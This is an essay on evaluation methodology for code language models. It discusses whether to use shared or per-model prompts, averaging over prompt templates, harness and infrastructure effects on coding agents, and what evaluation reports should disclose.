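The main argument for a shared prompt is that it removes one difference between the models. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of short Python programs, the second an edited copy of the first. In one task, the programs behave differently and the model has to identify the edit responsible. Qwen3-235B scored 43.51% with a basic instruction and 93.47% when the prompt also had a worked example and a request to reason step by step. Mistral-Small-24B scored 54.44% with the longer prompt. Mistral would have appeared 11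 points better if only Qwen had received the basic instruction, but Qwen leads by 39 points when both get the longer prompt.

A shared prompt also stops researchers from putting more effort into prompting one model than the others. A team with a new model might try many prompts for it and only one for each rival, which gives the new model an advantage even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose two models guess at random on CoderUJB's 940 defect-detection questions, and the team tries one prompt on the first model but reports the second model's best score from five prompts. The second model will come out ahead about five times in six, with an average lead of 1.9 points. However, a team can still pick a shared prompt that happens to suit its own model.

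Fixed prompts make it easier to repeat a study or add a model to it later. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) complain in their survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, that researchers' evaluation methods vary so much that it is hard to compare their approaches.

The last argument for using a single base prompt is that testing many would cost too much. One pass through CoderUJB takes almost 27,000 answers per model, and the harness has to compile and test nearly all of them. With 100 templates, each model would have to produce almost 2.7 million answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, lists a cost of $9,337 for testing OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Repeating that with 100 templates would have cost over $900,000. HELM's researchers tested some changes to their prompts, but left out all the commercial models because of the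 expense.

### The same words can have different effects

HELM tested 30 models, mostly on general language tasks, and used the same prompts with five worked examples wherever it could. HELM acknowledges that this suited some models better than others. T0++ was designed for zero-shot prompts, and T5 was not designed to learn from examples in the prompt or to follow instructions.

Changes in layout also affected models differently. With one layout, a model from Anthropic scored 67.3% on a set of questions about short passages, while the open model BLOOM fell from around 60% to 8.5%. Multiple-choice questions raised a similar problem because there are several ways to get an answer from a model. These are the accuracies of two models on the science questions in OpenBookQA, in percent:

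| Method | OPT-175B | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Show all the options and ask for a letter | 30.9 | 69.6 |
| Ask how probable each option is as a continuation | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, adjusted for how probable the option is by itself | 58.6 | 55.8 |

The Anthropic model leads by 39 points with the first method, but the two models are within 3 points of each other with either of the other methods. If each model gets the method that suits it best, the gap is 11 points. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* concludes that these results raise fundamental questions about what it means for uniform standardization to be fair.

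Changing a single word in a prompt can have opposite effects on closely related models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on general language tasks with large sets of paraphrased instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in requests for a word without a given letter lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. On another task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another, though this is an extreme case, taken from the pair of instructions whose rankings agreed least. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with 100 templates for code tasks, the models' best templates also overlapped little, though noise explains part of that.

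The official wording may also produce unusually high scores. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, the original wording added 21 points on average. Someone who phrased the request in their own words could therefore expect a score below the official one, by an amount that depends on the model.

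HELM answers some of these objections well. It treats the prompt as something a user would plausibly write, and suggests that it may be desirable for different models to work well with similar prompts. On this view, a model that fails because of a missing colon has a real weakness that a custom prompt would hide. The argument is strongest when the shared prompt resembles what people would send. It is weaker for a model such as T0++, whose users would have little reason to write a prompt with five examples.

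### One prompt in two versions

"The same prompt" can be hard to define when some models continue text and others answer requests. Zeng and colleagues gave the base models the completion version of each prompt and gave the instruction-tuned and commercial models the chat version. They assumed the two versions were equivalent.

This assumption matters for one of the study's main findings, that instruction tuning lowers scores for writing functions and tests. CodeLlama-13B scored 21.91% on function writing, and its instruction-tuned version scored 13.28%. But the tuned version had both extra training and a different prompt layout, so either could have caused the drop.

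Zeng and colleagues argue that unreadable answers didn't cause it, because 96% of the tuned model's functions were valid Java, compared with 94% of the base model's. However, the share that compiled fell from 63% to 41%, and the layout could have contributed. For example, if a chat request led the model to write its own version of the surrounding class, the code could be valid Java and still conflict with the real file.

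They also contrast this drop with HumanEval, where instruction tuning raised scores considerably, and attribute the difference to HumanEval's simpler problems. The full set of function-writing results for CodeLlama-13B, given as pass@1 percentages, suggests another possible explanation.

| Benchmark | Base | Instruction-tuned | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderUJB, Java | 21.91 | 13.28 | The study's own runs |
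| CoderEval, Java | 35.02 | 21.47 | The study's own runs |
| CoderEval, Python | 23.73 | 10.08 | The study's own runs |
| HumanEval, Java | 32.23 | 33.99 | Developers or a public leaderboard |
| HumanEval, Python | 35.07 | 50.60 | Developers or a public leaderboard |

The tuned model did worse in every set of scores that Zeng and colleagues produced themselves and better in both sets they took from elsewhere. The 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions show almost the same pattern, except that the smaller one's Java score on HumanEval fell by 0.4 points. HumanEval's problems are simpler, so the original explanation may be right. But other people ran those tests, possibly with prompts that suited the tuned models better, and the table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

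A direct test would run both models with both versions of the prompt, which is possible because an instruction-tuned model can still continue text. If the tuned model scored about 13% with both versions, its training probably caused the low score. If its score recovered with the completion version, the cause was probably the prompt's layout.

### How other studies divide the choice

Saghatchian and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with four prompts that included a worked example, a request to reason step by step, both, or neither. They then used the prompt with both additions for all five models. When Qwen was told to reason step by step, the example made almost no difference to how well it judged whether two programs behave the same way. It scored 99.69% with the example and 99.60% without, a difference of four program pairs out of 4,500.

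GPT-4.1-nano scored 55.49% with the example and 64.69% without it. The answer in the example was "no", and adding the example reduced the share of equivalent pairs the model recognized from 31.16% to 11.64%, so it made an existing bias towards "no" worse. In the published comparison, GPT-4.1-nano is 12 points behind Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the example only from GPT-4.1-nano's prompt would reduce the gap to 3 points, but Saghatchian and colleagues didn't test Llama without the example. They list the use of a single prompt among the study's limitations.

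In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the prompt differ between models. Their benchmark has about 4,500 questions on what real code does when it runs, such as how often a loop repeats. They tried five templates with each of 14 models on a sample of questions and found that the best template depended on the model but not on the task. They then used one template per model for all tasks.

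This avoids giving a model a template that suits it badly, and every model had the same number of chances. But noise can affect the choice. If a model is guessing on a sample of 100 independent yes-or-no questions and its five templates are equally good, the winning template will score about 6 points above the true level on that sample. The advantage will disappear on new questions, so the trial questions should be separate from those in the final score. When they describe the selection, Roy and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two separate.

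In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to predict what a program would return, and chose the prompt by type of model. They gave ordinary models worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, but gave reasoning models no examples so that they could reason in their own way.

The researchers also used a temperature of 0.2 for the ordinary models and 0.6 for two of the reasoning models, which tended to repeat themselves endlessly at lower temperatures. They limited answers from two model families to 4,096 tokens because longer answers from those models consisted of endless loops.

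These choices are reasonable, but they affect some of the study's comparisons more than others. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a non-reasoning model, correctly predicted the output of 99.6% of a set of common list-processing programs. When the researchers made a small change to each program that altered its output, the score fell to 73.4%. The model had the same prompt and settings both times, so the different treatment of other models can't explain the drop. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 95.7% on the altered programs. The researchers ran each model in the way they thought best for it, so part of QwQ's 22-point lead over Qwen could come from the prompts or settings.

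HELM kept the prompt's wording fixed and ran every test three times, each time with a different set of five worked examples that all the models shared. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst runs was below 3 points. But on one question-answering task, davinci scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6, and a study with only one set of examples could have reported any of those scores. HELM didn't vary the rest of the prompt, so a layout that handicaps a model would lower its score in all three runs.

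### Averaging over prompts or finding the best one

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right score depends on who will use it. A company building one product will normally put every request into the same template, so it should compare each model's best score across many templates. They recommend checking the chosen template on new questions. The developer of a general model should report the average score across templates, because users will word their requests in many ways.

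A model's best score across a set of instructions can be much higher than its average. In a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best score, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all the instructions. They would be good choices only for someone who had found the right wording.

For someone who needs both, Mizrahi and colleagues suggest a combined score. With scores written as proportions, it is

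combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

A model whose best and average scores are equal keeps its full best score. The further the average falls below the best, the larger the deduction from the best score.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't have to take much more compute than using one. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each question, so a single pass through the benchmark gave an estimate of the average. They repeated this 20 times to make the estimate steadier. If two models are being compared, both should get the same paraphrase for each question, so that neither gets better prompts by chance.

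An average doesn't show how bad the worst templates are. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents PromptEval, a method for estimating the whole range of scores. It runs a small share of the possible pairs of template and question, and uses patterns in the results to estimate the rest. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. The paper's main tests used general language benchmarks, so they don't show how well the method would work for code generation.

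Another approach is to optimize the prompt for each model. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) did this for four small models on four code tasks. They collected questions where a model's result changed when it reasoned before answering, and had larger models turn the lessons from those questions into short advice for the prompt. They used separate sets of questions to write the advice, choose between versions and measure the final score.

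When the small models answered without reasoning first, their own optimized prompts raised their scores by 3.5 points on average. Prompts made for a different model raised them by 1.3 points. The difference was largest in the task of finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, where a model's own prompt added 3.5 points and another model's prompt subtracted 0.7. These are the scores on that task's 800 questions, in percent:

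| Model | Original prompt | Own optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 64.8 |

Qwen3-8B gains 7.9 points, a highly significant increase, and moves from last place to second. However, the exact order of the bottom three models is uncertain because they are within 4 points of each other in both columns. The top model is clear with either policy.

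The models' order also depends on how the researchers optimize the prompts. Faisal and colleagues repeated the work with GEPA, an established program for improving prompts. The two methods were equally good on average across all the tasks, but on this task Gemma-4-E2B scored 18.9 points higher with GEPA's prompt. That brought it to about 82%, far above Qwen3-8B's score in the table. A model's "best" prompt is therefore the best one that a particular method found with a particular budget. For a fair comparison, the method and budget should be the same for every model.

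### Two Qwen models and several rankings

In Cheng and Mastropaolo's experiment, two models' Java scores with and without three fixed examples show how much the policy can matter. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved.

| Policy | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-32B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt for both | 32.61 | 37.39 | Which model is better without examples? |
| Fixed examples for both | 29.57 | 6.96 | Which is better with these three examples? |
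| Average of the two prompts | 31.1 | 22.2 | Which is better for users who are equally likely to send either prompt? |
| Each model's better prompt | 32.61 | 37.39 | Which is better once someone has chosen between the prompts for each model? |
| Combined score | 32.1 | 31.7 | Which is better if both the best score and consistency count? |

The first two policies give the models identical prompts but produce different winners. The small model leads by 9 points on the average, the large model leads by 5 on the better prompt, and the two almost tie on the combined score.

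With fixed examples, Qwen-1.5B solved 52 more of the 230 tasks than Qwen-32B, which is far too many to be chance. With the zero-shot prompt, Qwen-32B solved only 11 more, a lead of about one standard error if the scores are independent. This is only weak evidence that the larger model is better without the examples.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Qwen-32B leads by 4.8 points with the zero-shot prompt but trails by 22.6 with the examples, so it comes out ahead on average only if at least 83% of the prompts are zero-shot. An even split would make sense for a company whose users send both kinds equally often. For a developer who can leave out the examples, an even split includes a deficit that is easy to avoid.

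A developer choosing a model for a product should normally compare models using the best prompt they can find for each. A model's average score across prompts is more useful to someone who can't control how people write their requests. A shared prompt works well for measuring the effect of a change in training, provided that it suits both versions of the model.

### Agents need a shared harness as well

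A coding agent's results depend on its whole harness, not only its first prompt. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study of context files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73.2% of the new tasks in Claude Code without a context file, and GPT-5.2 completed 65.2% in Codex. Because both the model and the harness differed, we can't tell how much of the 8-point gap comes from the models. The study could still test whether a context file helps, because each agent used the same harness with and without the file.

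To compare the models themselves, researchers can run them all in one simple agent with the same short instructions, command-running tool and limits. This has the same advantages and drawbacks as a shared base prompt. It removes the developers' own software from the comparison, but it may handicap a model whose developer trained it to use different tools. It also doesn't measure what customers will get from the finished products.

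Testing models with the same harness can rank them correctly but still give a wrong picture of what they can do. In the experiment with two base models as agents, both scored far lower with JSON than with the other layout, but the gap between them barely changed. A study that used only JSON would have ranked them correctly but made both look nearly incapable of the work.

The same limit can also affect models differently. A cap on output length may cut off a reasoning model that was close to an answer, but only stop another model that was stuck in a loop. A small context window is a bigger problem for an agent that reads many files than for one that reads few.

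The computers that run an evaluation can also change its result, an effect called infrastructure noise. A correct program can fail if the machine runs out of memory during a test suite. If the service hosting the model is slow, an agent may reach its time limit before finishing.

Khatri's experiment with the compiler opshin shows how a time limit could turn a difference in speed into a difference in success. Claude Code took an average of 45 minutes per attempt without the project's instruction file and 34 minutes with it. A 40-minute limit would probably have stopped more of the attempts without the file, so the file would have appeared to make the agent better at programming when it had mainly saved time. A team that needs answers within 40 minutes would still benefit from the file.

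Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same type of machine for every model and setting limits that few attempts reach. They can also alternate between models, so that a slow period affects all of them. Repeating an attempt after a server failure is reasonable if the rule is the same for every model and doesn't depend on how well the attempt was going.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a prompt policy without seeing the prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the papers introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose the instruction templates behind their scores. One reason to keep templates private is to stop them from leaking into training data, but secrecy also prevents others from repeating the comparison. HELM, by contrast, published the exact prompts along with the models' responses.

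A report that compares code models should include:

- **The full prompt.** Show everything the model received for at least one question, including the system prompt, worked examples and chat markers, and release the code that builds the other prompts.
- **How the researchers chose it.** State how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the trial questions also count towards the final scores.
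- **Differences between models.** List any differences in prompt version, temperature, length limit or number of attempts, with the reason for each.
- **Scoring.** Give the extraction rule and each model's number of invalid answers.
- **Results for each question.** These let readers make paired comparisons and check whether a few questions decide the ranking.
- **Model versions and dates.** A company can change the model behind an online service without changing its name.
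- **The harness and machines, for agents.** Give the software version, tools, time and memory limits, and the number of attempts that ended because of a limit or a technical failure.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also recommends that developers state how others should evaluate their models, which would give researchers a documented alternative to the shared prompt. A study that can add only one experiment could run each model with its developer's recommended prompt as well as the shared one. If the ranking stays the same, readers don't have to decide which choice of prompt is fairer. If it changes, the report should give both rankings.
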